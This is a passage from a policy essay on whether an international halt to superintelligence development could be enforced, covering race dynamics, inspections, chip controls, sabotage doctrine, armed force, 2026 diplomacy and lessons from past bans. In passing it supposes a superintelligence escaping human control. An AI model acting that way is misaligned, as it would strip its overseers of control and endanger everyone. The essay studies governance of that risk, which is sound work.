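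As with developers, a government's choice depends on how likely it believes a catastrophe to be. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 200, a leader who puts its chance at 1 percent is in a prisoner's dilemma. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that a state might be reckless enough to go ahead if it saw a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. With the numbers used here, such a state would hold back only if it was 95 percent sure that its rival would too. The companion replies that the real odds are far worse and that leaders who understood this would want a treaty to save their own lives, but it leaves open whether they will come to believe it.

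Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic about a race that has already begun. In the table, a state whose rival is racing does 9 units better by racing too, whether a catastrophe does 50 or 200 units of harm. The amount of harm makes no difference because the state suffers it whether or not it races. Tan finds the same effect in a more detailed model where each side chooses when to deploy its system. A larger catastrophe widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions under which rational states deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters would not slow the race, since the winner would still take everything.

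This result holds only if a second racer adds no danger. If it doubled the chance of catastrophe to 20 percent, the payoffs against a racing rival, in the right-hand column, would be −40 for racing and −29 for holding back. A frightened state would then do better to stop alone. Tan also assumes that whoever comes second gets almost nothing, and nobody knows whether that is true. States would have less reason to race if the winner had to share the benefits, and Tan recommends such sharing along with heavy liability.

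The race may also be less established than these models assume. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If so, American fears of a rival could lead to policies that prompt another country to start racing.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Good inspections may not be enough to solve a coordination problem between two states, because a state may refuse them even if it intends to comply. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the American political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why rivals seldom agree to arm less, even though doing so would often save them money and leave them equally safe. They argue that inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but what they see may also help an enemy attack it. If the rival needs to see more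 than the state can safely reveal, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman found this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the arms races between the world wars and in the Cold War.

Inspecting data centers that armed forces use could expose military secrets. To check for forbidden training, inspectors need to know where the chips are, how they connect and how much power they use. An enemy planning an attack would want much the same information. If inspectors also examined the code, they might learn which targets an intelligence agency was studying or how its cyberweapons worked. The American military now has agreements to run advanced AI on its classified networks, so any treaty negotiated today would face this problem.

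Exempting military sites would be the simplest solution, but it would leave a very large gap. Under the assumptions in MIRI's timetable, an exempt site with 10,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about four months. The gap is also hard to narrow because the same chips do civilian and military work. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in a 2023 article that arms control is hardest for technologies like this, whose military uses look like civilian ones and are closely mixed with them. Inspectors have to look closely to tell the uses apart, which exposes more secrets when the two are mixed.

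AI inspectors that reported only violations might protect these secrets. But both states would have to trust the inspectors, and each would have a reason to build in a weakness it could exploit later. Switching the chips off is more reliable, since an idle chip reveals little about military operations. A total shutdown may therefore be easier to verify than a limit on training, but armed forces would presumably insist on running their existing models.

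### Withholding chips and trade

The mildest way to pressure a state that refuses to join is to stop selling it chips, as MIRI's draft would do. This should work well against the many countries that cannot make advanced chips themselves. China is a harder case. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026), the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200, from Nvidia's second tier. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to develop its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind.

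If Bessent is right, the controls limit China's computing power for now, but they also give China a reason to become independent of foreign suppliers. Once it is, the threat to withhold chips will have no effect.

A threat to withhold chips also works only if the state can expect to get them by complying. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) draws this point from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that deterrence requires both a credible threat against a rival that does not cooperate and credible restraint towards one that does. Amodei's September essay called for similar limits on the pace of AI development in China, but supported keeping the chip controls. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that China would be denied the chips whether or not it complied.

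Broader economic sanctions could hurt even a state that made its own chips. But the United States and China can each veto sanctions in the UN Security Council, and each can retaliate against countries that impose them without the Council's approval. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. American officials were still trying to restore the supply more than a year later, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026).

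Sanctions are also slow. A state with 100,000 chips could finish a forbidden training run within weeks, long before a trade embargo changed its government's mind. Sanctions might deter a state from starting or punish it afterwards, but they could not interrupt the run.

### Threatening to sabotage rival projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a faster way to get states to comply. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect a voluntary moratorium to fail because armed forces want the capabilities that are supposed to trigger it, such as hacking. Even a signed treaty would be ineffective without verification, since each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would continue its own work. Some states would break their promises unless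 they feared force.

Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that made a bid for superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project. A rival would have good reason to do so whether it expected the project to succeed or to escape human control. The responses would become more severe in steps:

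1. Spying on the project
2. Covert sabotage that makes training fail or produces a disappointing model
3. Open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants
4. Missile or bomb attacks on the same targets
5. Attacks or threats against things unrelated to AI

Hendrycks and colleagues say this standoff already exists, because data centers are large, fragile and easy to find. Burying one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could raise a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. To make the standoff safer, they want governments to explain in advance what they would do at each step, keep large data centers away from cities and agree not to fortify them. The threat of sabotage would also give states a reason to accept inspections,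 because a state that could show its data centers only served customers would be less likely to have them sabotaged.

States can sabotage a rival's program without a treaty, and they have done so before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear project, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. North Korea now has nuclear weapons, so these examples do not suggest that sabotage alone can stop a determined state for good.

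*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also points out that the standoff is stable only if each side can see and damage the other's projects. Satellites can find the largest data centers but cannot show what the chips inside are calculating. As training comes to need fewer chips, rivals will have more sites to watch and less time to act. They would also have to decide which projects were dangerous enough to attack. They might attack an ordinary commercial model because they overestimated it, or overlook a dangerous project because it looked ordinary.

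Better security could also make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to preserve their shared vulnerability by agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002. Under the plan, companies would also protect their weights from terrorists while leaving their training runs exposed to foreign governments, and it is not clear that they could do both.

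*Demonstrating Restraint* considers ways for a state to prove that it would leave a cooperative rival alone. One speculative idea is for the United States to build valuable AI systems or weapons that would automatically get worse if credible evidence showed that it had broken its promise. But the United States could then train new systems without this mechanism, and detecting them would require the same inspections that the idea was meant to make less important.

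How long sabotage could maintain a halt depends on how often states try to build superintelligence. If there were one serious attempt every ten years and sabotage stopped 90 percent of them, the halt would have a 59 percent chance of lasting 50 years. A 99 percent chance would require stopping 99.8 percent of attempts. If each act of sabotage carried a 5 percent risk of war, five of them would carry a total risk of 23 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues expect MAIM to postpone superintelligence, and write that the standoff is "not meant to persist for decades".

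### Armed force

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, the treaty's advocates accept that members might, as a last resort, have to attack a state that kept building superintelligence despite every other kind of pressure, and that the attack would be justified even if it led to war. They want members to state this clearly in advance so that nobody miscalculates. They argue that if the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all declared that they would treat such a project as a threat to their lives, even a leader who thought the danger imaginary would probably not risk going ahead.

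The United States' limited strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 shows that a government will sometimes bomb another country's facilities to keep it from getting a dangerous technology. But the strike did not end the conflict, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

The United States and China, the two states most able to build superintelligence, both have nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, before China had the bomb, the United States seriously considered crippling its nuclear program but did not. An attack on Chinese data centers today would be far more dangerous, as would a Chinese attack on American ones. To launch one, a government would have to believe that letting the other side's project continue was worse than risking nuclear war.

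Suppose a government is considering an attack on a rival's forbidden AI project. The attack has a 20 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that would do the government 100 units of harm, and the project would do it 200 units of harm if it ended in catastrophe. Even if the attack were certain to stop the project, it would make sense only if the government thought the chance of catastrophe was above 10 percent. Many governments do not think so today, and a violator who knew that would have little reason to fear an attack.

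This weakens the threat of force in the cases where it is most needed. If all the nuclear powers believed that superintelligence would kill everyone, they would have little desire to build it, and force would hardly be necessary. If one of them did not believe this, force would be necessary but might start a nuclear war. The threat is most useful against a smaller state with no nuclear weapons and no powerful ally, but such a state would also be the easiest to deprive of chips.

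Mistaken intelligence is another danger. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because they believed it had weapons of mass destruction, but they found no stockpiles. Forbidden training is easier to confuse with ordinary activity than a weapons factory is, so a coalition that acted without proof might bomb a data center used only to answer customers' questions. If it waited for proof, somebody might copy the finished weights to another country before it attacked.

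### Whether states would keep complying

A state might join a treaty and follow it for years, then stop when its interests or its government changed. Koonin thinks states usually comply with international agreements while it is easy and stop when it becomes burdensome. He points to the climate agreements made at Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris. Some states withdrew, others quietly revised their targets, and emissions kept rising. He argues that giving up AI would be harder because AI also helps armies and intelligence agencies. States would be more tempted to cheat as AI became more important in war.

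Koonin also thinks a treaty would burden countries unequally. Outsiders could see whether a democracy with open research was complying, but an authoritarian state could treat compliance as optional, so the treaty would restrain the wrong countries. This argument is weaker if inspectors can reliably find large training runs, and Koonin underestimates the evidence those runs leave. The argument is stronger for research, which governments can hide more easily.

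Koonin also argues that most countries lost little by not building nuclear weapons, whereas a halt to AI could deprive them of better cancer diagnosis, new medicines, higher crop yields and faster economic growth. He expects doctors, farmers, teachers and software developers to oppose a halt, and doubts that any government could resist them indefinitely.

That overstates what people would lose at the start, since MIRI's draft would let them keep today's models and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid only superintelligence. But the loss would grow over time as people imagined what newer models might have done. If a government cited the lives that existing medical AI was saving, its opponents could point to patients whom a better model might have saved.

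Voters seem less attached to fast progress than Koonin assumes. In a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute in July 2023, 72 percent of American voters wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64 percent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, while 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites another poll in which 53 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity.

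These results contradict Koonin's claim that Americans who resist AI object overwhelmingly to how people use it and not to its development. But the two organisations that commissioned the polls on development both campaign for stricter rules, and wanting slower progress is not the same as wanting a halt. Respondents can also tell a pollster that AI should slow down without having to give anything up. Support might fall if a ban caused a stock-market crash or if China appeared to be pulling ahead. People who lose money or work because of a rule also tend to campaign harder than those who benefit a little from it, so a ban could have majority support and still fail in Congress.

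A later government could also repeal a ban. Koonin recounts a recent example on a smaller scale, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration rescinded in January 2025. A new president can cancel an executive order alone, whereas repealing a law takes a vote in Congress. But a ban would have to survive many elections. If each of the next 12 presidential elections had a 5 percent chance of leading to repeal, the ban would have a 54 percent chance of surviving them all. For a 99 percent chance, the risk at each election would have to be about 1 in 1,200.

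The prospect of repeal could weaken compliance long before any repeal. Suppose China needs to be 90 percent sure that the United States will hold back. With a 5 percent risk of repeal at each election, its confidence would fall below that level by the third election. China might start preparing much sooner, by training researchers or building spare chip factories, and American officials who noticed would have a reason to do the same. Elections don't create this risk in an authoritarian state, but its leader can reverse a policy without persuading a legislature, and a successor might not share the leader's fears.

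Restraint may last longer if each state wants it for its own reasons. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), gives the example of a 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's, so neither had a reason to abandon it if it found the other cheating. This works when a state loses little by holding back alone, but many officials think a state that held back alone on superintelligence would lose a lot.

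### What governments have said since September 2026

Both the Chinese government and Chinese newspapers reacted to Amodei's essay of 12 September. The Global Times, a tabloid under the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, often takes a harsher line than Chinese diplomats, and its editorials are not statements of policy. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that one of these editorials called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for curbing China's AI development. In a longer article four days later, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), Chinese analysts accused the American companies of trying to turn a temporary lead into permanent barriers. They noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and buying enormous amounts of computing power while it called for restraint.

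On 14 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. He said that all parties should promote open and inclusive development of AI, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would harm efforts to govern it. Guo rejected the hostility towards China but did not say whether China would accept limits that applied equally to the United States.

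China would also have commercial reasons to refuse. According to the Global Times, Chinese models account for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, a larger share than American models. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would regard any pressure to restrict its open models as an attempt to hold back its industry in the name of safety.

On the same day as Guo's statement, President Trump rejected a slowdown. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, and accused "very negative forces" of exaggerating the danger.

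The UN General Assembly opened a week later. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) reports that Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better reporting of incidents. Aguirre wanted more, including a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that improves itself. The 22 countries are about a ninth of the UN's members, and a state could promise to keep AI under human control while continuing to make it more capable.

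Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for each government to alert the other to serious incidents. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. The Chinese government calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

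By mid-November, neither government had said publicly what would count as an incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who fears that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The danger would be greater under MAIM, because a training run can fail by itself and leave its owner wondering whether a rival caused the failure. A working channel would help reduce that danger, but it would not limit either country's AI.

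MacCarthy and Schonander think talks between the United States and China should aim only to exchange technical advice, because the two governments trust each other too little for a treaty or even shared norms. They say an earlier meeting in Geneva in May 2024 achieved little because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats and political officials.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that both agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Neither president committed to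 limiting how capable his country's AI becomes. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

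## What earlier bans achieved

No government has yet tried to halt AI development, so the best evidence of how well a halt might hold comes from bans on other technologies. The useful questions about each ban are what it forbade, how anyone checked compliance, who broke it and how long they went unnoticed, and whether it prevented the technology or only limited it.

### Nuclear weapons

The first plan for controlling nuclear weapons resembled a halt. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946, an international body would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. One of them concludes that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance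 permanent. Chinese analysts said much the same about Amodei's essay 80 years later. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions proposals for a similar monopoly on advanced AI research and predicts that they will meet some of the same obstacles.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is less ambitious. It lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to acquire them. Those members declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check the declarations, aiming to meet the detection goals described earlier. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

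Most countries that considered building nuclear weapons did not build them. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 that at least explored the idea, 17 that started a weapons programme and ten that obtained weapons. Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, gave MIT News slightly different figures of 29, 19 and ten, presumably because it is hard to say when interest becomes a programme. South Africa later gave up its weapons, which leaves nine nuclear states.

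The treaty was only one reason for this. Switzer (2024), in a review of Narang's book *Seeking The Bomb*, reports that Sweden and Switzerland pursued nuclear weapons until the late 1960s and stopped mainly because they were unsure whether a bomb would make them safer. West Germany and Japan had American protection.

Narang found that ten states had tried to build a bomb in secret and that only South Africa had succeeded. It built six bombs and dismantled them in 1989, according to an article on the history site Bunk, and disclosed them in 1993. American officials had suspected a programme but knew few details. South Africa did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1991, so building the bombs did not violate it, but a halt to advanced AI development would have to stop non-members too.

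Iraq did join, and its case shows how much a member could hide. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay describe what they and other inspectors found there after the 1991 Gulf War. Over ten years Iraq had spent perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion and employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Some of the early work took place at Tuwaitha, where IAEA inspectors regularly checked two declared reactors.

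Western experts missed the programme partly because Iraq chose a method they thought unpromising. It separated uranium with large electromagnets, as the United States had done in the 1940s, and started from declassified American data. Any research laboratory could buy the components. Iraq ordered the iron cores from Europe in a rough form that would not arouse suspicion and finished them at home. Its plant at Tarmiya had room for 70 separators, enough to make material for one or two bombs a year, and eight were running when the war began.

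The discovery owed a lot to luck. An American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building at Tarmiya, and hundreds of people rushed to remove equipment, which showed analysts that the building mattered. A defector later explained what it was for. By then Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

Iraq's case is a warning for any plan that relies on informants. If each person had a 1 percent chance per year of exposing a project, the rate used earlier for illustration, a project with 200 staff would probably be exposed within a year. Yet Iraq kept its project secret for about nine years with up to 27,000 people. Many of them may not have known what they were building, and those who did had good reason to fear the government. A secret AI project in a police state would have the same advantages with far fewer staff.

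Iran's secret nuclear work went undetected for longer. Opponents of its government revealed two hidden sites in 2002, and Security Council Report's *GOV/2004/83*, a summary of an IAEA report, notes 15 failures by Iran to meet its obligations since 1985.

In 2007, Israel bombed a secret reactor in Syria that, by Narang's account, was within weeks of completion. Even after the bombing, nobody outside Syria could account for the fuel. Inspectors returned in August 2026, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, and the new government showed them a second site. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor* reports that they found about 73 tons of uranium metal, 55 tons of it in fuel rods. The head of the IAEA said the reactor's design suited it to making weapons material, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*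 (2026). The uranium had stayed hidden for almost 19 years after the bombing drew the world's attention to it, and a copy of an AI model's weights would be much easier to hide.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) summarises the record more favourably. Seven states pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the treaty, and none obtained them as a member. (North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.) Nobody has diverted a bomb's worth of material from a declared site under the treaty's standard inspections, though those inspections missed secret sites in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Baker knows of no major failure under the additional protocol, which the IAEA introduced after the secret sites in Iraq were discovered, but hardly any state has tested it.

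Baker also finds that the IAEA relies on national intelligence agencies to find secret nuclear facilities. It has investigated such facilities in four states, and its routine work did not lead it to any of them first. Tips from those agencies were the main reason for three of the investigations, and the fourth followed Iraq's defeat in war. AI inspectors would probably need the same help, but the states with the best intelligence agencies are also the ones they would most need to inspect.

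Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, use this history to estimate how often secret attempts occur. They count four that came to light between 1991 and 2024, or two excluding Iraq and North Korea, whose programmes began earlier. They estimate a 5 percent chance of an attempt each year and a 90 percent chance of detecting it. If governments stopped every attempt they detected, the chance of going 50 years without a secret success would be 78 percent. The true chance may be lower, because nobody can count the programmes that stayed hidden.

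Allison and Herzog also model what happens when the tools for building a bomb in secret improve faster than the tools for detecting one. If AI capabilities level off, the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years is 16 percent. If they double every seven months, and more states try as their prospects improve, the chance is 76 percent. Three large, early upgrades to detection almost remove the risk in the first case but leave it at about 59 percent in the second. Allison and Herzog chose these inputs for plausibility and do not offer the results as forecasts. But a halt to AI would face a similar problem, because better algorithms would keep shrinking the projects that inspectors have to find.

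### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but allows research for peaceful and protective purposes. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that worked on weapons. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, estimated that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that believable. Matthew Meselson and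 colleagues settled the question in the journal *Science* in 1994 by showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

The first senior defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, revealed the scale of the programme in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Alibek later said he had believed that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme, which President Nixon had ended in 1969. Joy took Nixon's decision as a model for giving up dangerous technologies. But this best-known case of a country renouncing a weapon did not persuade its main rival to do the same, and the rival may not even have believed it.

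The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has achieved more than most arms treaties. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, it has inspectors. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors confirmed in July 2023 that the last of them had been destroyed.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avoid an American attack, after its forces had killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which other countries removed and destroyed. Inspectors soon noticed gaps in the declaration. In April 2017, another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. Russia then used its veto to end the investigators' mandate. After Assad's fall, inspectors estimated that more than 100 sites might have been involved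 in the programme, whereas his government had declared 27. Detecting the violation did not stop it, because Russia protected Syria on the Security Council.

### CFCs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and foam that destroy the ozone layer. Every UN member has joined, and production of the substances it controls has fallen by nearly 99 percent. States report what they make and use. Scientists measure the gases in the air, so they can check the reports without anyone's permission.

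Members had agreed to end CFC production worldwide by 2010. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions of one of the gases, CFC-11, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mostly to two provinces. The likely source was factories making insulating foam. China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions were back to about their earlier level.

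The violation therefore lasted five or six years before anyone announced it, even though the evidence was spreading through the atmosphere. Scientists had to rule out other explanations, such as changing winds or leaks from old foam. Still, this is the most successful of the bans. Cheap substitutes were available, the worst offenders were private firms that their own government was willing to close, and a few extra years of emissions did little damage.

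### Human cloning and gene editing

In 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of human babies. No worldwide treaty bans it, and a 2005 UN declaration against human cloning is not binding. Nobody inspects fertility clinics for clones, so the bans depend on national law, professional disapproval and the difficulty of keeping a baby secret. A few people have claimed to have cloned a baby, but nobody has confirmed such a birth in the almost 30 years since Dolly was announced.

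Bans on human reproductive cloning appear to have prevented it, but there was little demand for it. Chinese scientists who cloned monkeys in 2018 implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two live births. Few parents would accept a success rate that low when other fertility treatments work far better.

Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way its descendants can inherit, became much easier after 2012 with a technique called CRISPR. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none expressly permitted it. China's rules also forbade it but set no clear criminal penalty. In 2017 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui began recruiting couples for an attempt to make babies resistant to HIV. A journalist exposed the project about 20 months later, in November 2018, after twin girls had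 been born. A third child followed in 2019. A few foreign scientists had known about the pregnancy for months but had not reported it publicly.

A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and China later made such work a specific crime. No one is known to have repeated it. The rules have worked so far if their purpose was to keep the practice rare, but they failed to ensure that nobody ever did it, since He did so within six years of the invention that made it practical.

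| What the ban forbids | How anyone checks | Main known breaches | Time before discovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear states (1970) | Declarations, inspections, spying | Iraq, Iran, Libya, Syria, North Korea | About 9 years in Iraq, 17 in Iran | Limited: nine states have weapons |
| Biological weapons (1975) | No inspectors | Soviet Union | 14 years | Limited |
| Chemical weapons (1997) | Declarations and inspections | Syria | 3.5 years until sarin use | Limited: declared stocks destroyed, some use continued |
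| CFC production (1989) | National reports and air samples | Foam makers in China | 5 to 6 years | Nearly ended |
| Cloned babies (national laws from the 1990s) | Ordinary policing and professional norms | None confirmed | None known | Apparently prevented |
| Gene-edited babies (national rules) | Ethics committees and professional norms | He Jiankui | 20 months | Three known births, no known repetition |

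### What carries over to AI

Plans for halting AI borrow from these treaties. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites the nuclear and chemical treaties as models for a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips that would let governments stop large training runs. Hatz argues that comparisons can be useful even where AI is very different, since it helps to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. How much of the record applies to AI depends on which features it shares with the earlier technologies.

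AI is most like nuclear weapons in having a physical bottleneck. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and frontier training needs chips that few firms can make. Baker thinks that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on large-scale training would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. Governments may not want to disclose where their data centers are, for example, but nearly all states disclosed their nuclear power plants, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear missiles. Baker's conclusion covers only training on thousands of specialised chips, and it depends on someone developing a secure way to check what the chips have done. The bottleneck may also not last as long for AI, because the compute needed to train a given model falls every year. And Iraq got round controls on the best-known enrichment technology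 by returning to an older method whose parts were not controlled.

As Koonin argues, AI leaves fewer visible traces than most of these technologies, though large data centers are an exception. Scher considers AI research harder to detect than past weapons programmes. In this respect it is more like the Soviet biological weapons programme than Iraq's uranium programme. Even conspicuous evidence can take years to interpret. Missiles need test flights, which satellites and radar can observe, yet by Baker's account the United States did not accuse Russia of building a missile banned by a 1987 treaty until about five years after its development began.

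What states would give up under a ban has usually depended on its military value. The United States gave up biological weapons when it had nuclear weapons and saw little use for biological ones. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons have kept them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine handed over the Soviet nuclear weapons on their soil in the 1990s in return for economic and security assistance, but Russia controlled the launch codes. None of these cases involved a leading power giving up a weapon that it thought would decide its next war. A ban on superintelligence would require both the United States and China to do that.

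Commercial value is a bigger obstacle to banning advanced AI than it was to banning any of the weapons. CFCs were profitable, but their makers could sell substitutes. The nearest substitutes for advanced AI are narrow systems and existing models. Nuclear power suggests that permitted commercial uses can sometimes help a ban. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that a civil programme makes a secret weapons programme more likely to be detected and sanctions more costly for the state. Similarly, a country that kept its chips under a treaty would have inspectors on site and could lose its supply of computing power if it cheated. But a data center, unlike a nuclear power plant, could switch from permitted to forbidden work just by changing its software.

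AI is also easier to copy than anything else in the table except perhaps a germ. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent for restricting research. The act made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it, a rule known as "born secret". But Soviet spies had already taken much of the design of the American bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. The Soviet Union still had to build reactors to make the plutonium, whereas someone who stole the weights of a finished AI model would need only the chips to run it.

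### When one breach is enough

After India's first nuclear test in 1974, the CIA judged that ten more countries had the potential and the incentives to build nuclear weapons. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did. That is a considerable success for nonproliferation policy, which was meant to keep nuclear war unlikely.

The same record is a failure if the goal is a halt. Four states, counting India, have joined the nuclear powers in the 56 years since the treaty took effect, or about one every 14 years. If a ban on superintelligence were breached at that rate, the chance of going 50 years without a breach would be about 3 percent. For a halt, it does not matter that most countries complied, or that three of the four had not signed the treaty when they built their weapons.

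The comparison is somewhat unfair to bans, because all four states were copying a weapon that they knew would work. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and invention may be easier to stop than copying. Investors are less willing to pay for a project that may fail, and an inventor has no finished design to steal. Human cloning supports this view. Gene editing counts against it, since one determined scientist with modest funds was the first to do what almost everyone in the field had agreed not to do.

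Governments also had time to strengthen earlier bans after they failed. The discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme led to the additional protocol, and the CFC-11 findings led China to close illegal factories. Allison and Herzog observe that nuclear detection has improved in bursts, each after a crisis. Baker recommends that governments start with an incomplete system for AI and strengthen it later, because every strong system for verifying nuclear agreements grew out of a weaker one. That is sensible as long as the world can survive the first breach, but if the breach produces a superintelligence that nobody can control, governments may have no opportunity to improve the rules.

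A low limit on training would leave some room for such learning. If it were set far below the dangerous level, the first people to break it would probably build something illegal but harmless, and governments could fix the weakness they had exploited. The margin would shrink as methods improved, and it would not help against a state that went straight to a much larger training run.

### How often people hold back

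These famous bans may give too gloomy a picture. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argues that states have given up or delayed promising technologies much more often than people remember. The physicist Edward Teller's proposed bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, although an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. In the early 1990s an American defence agency cancelled a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think".

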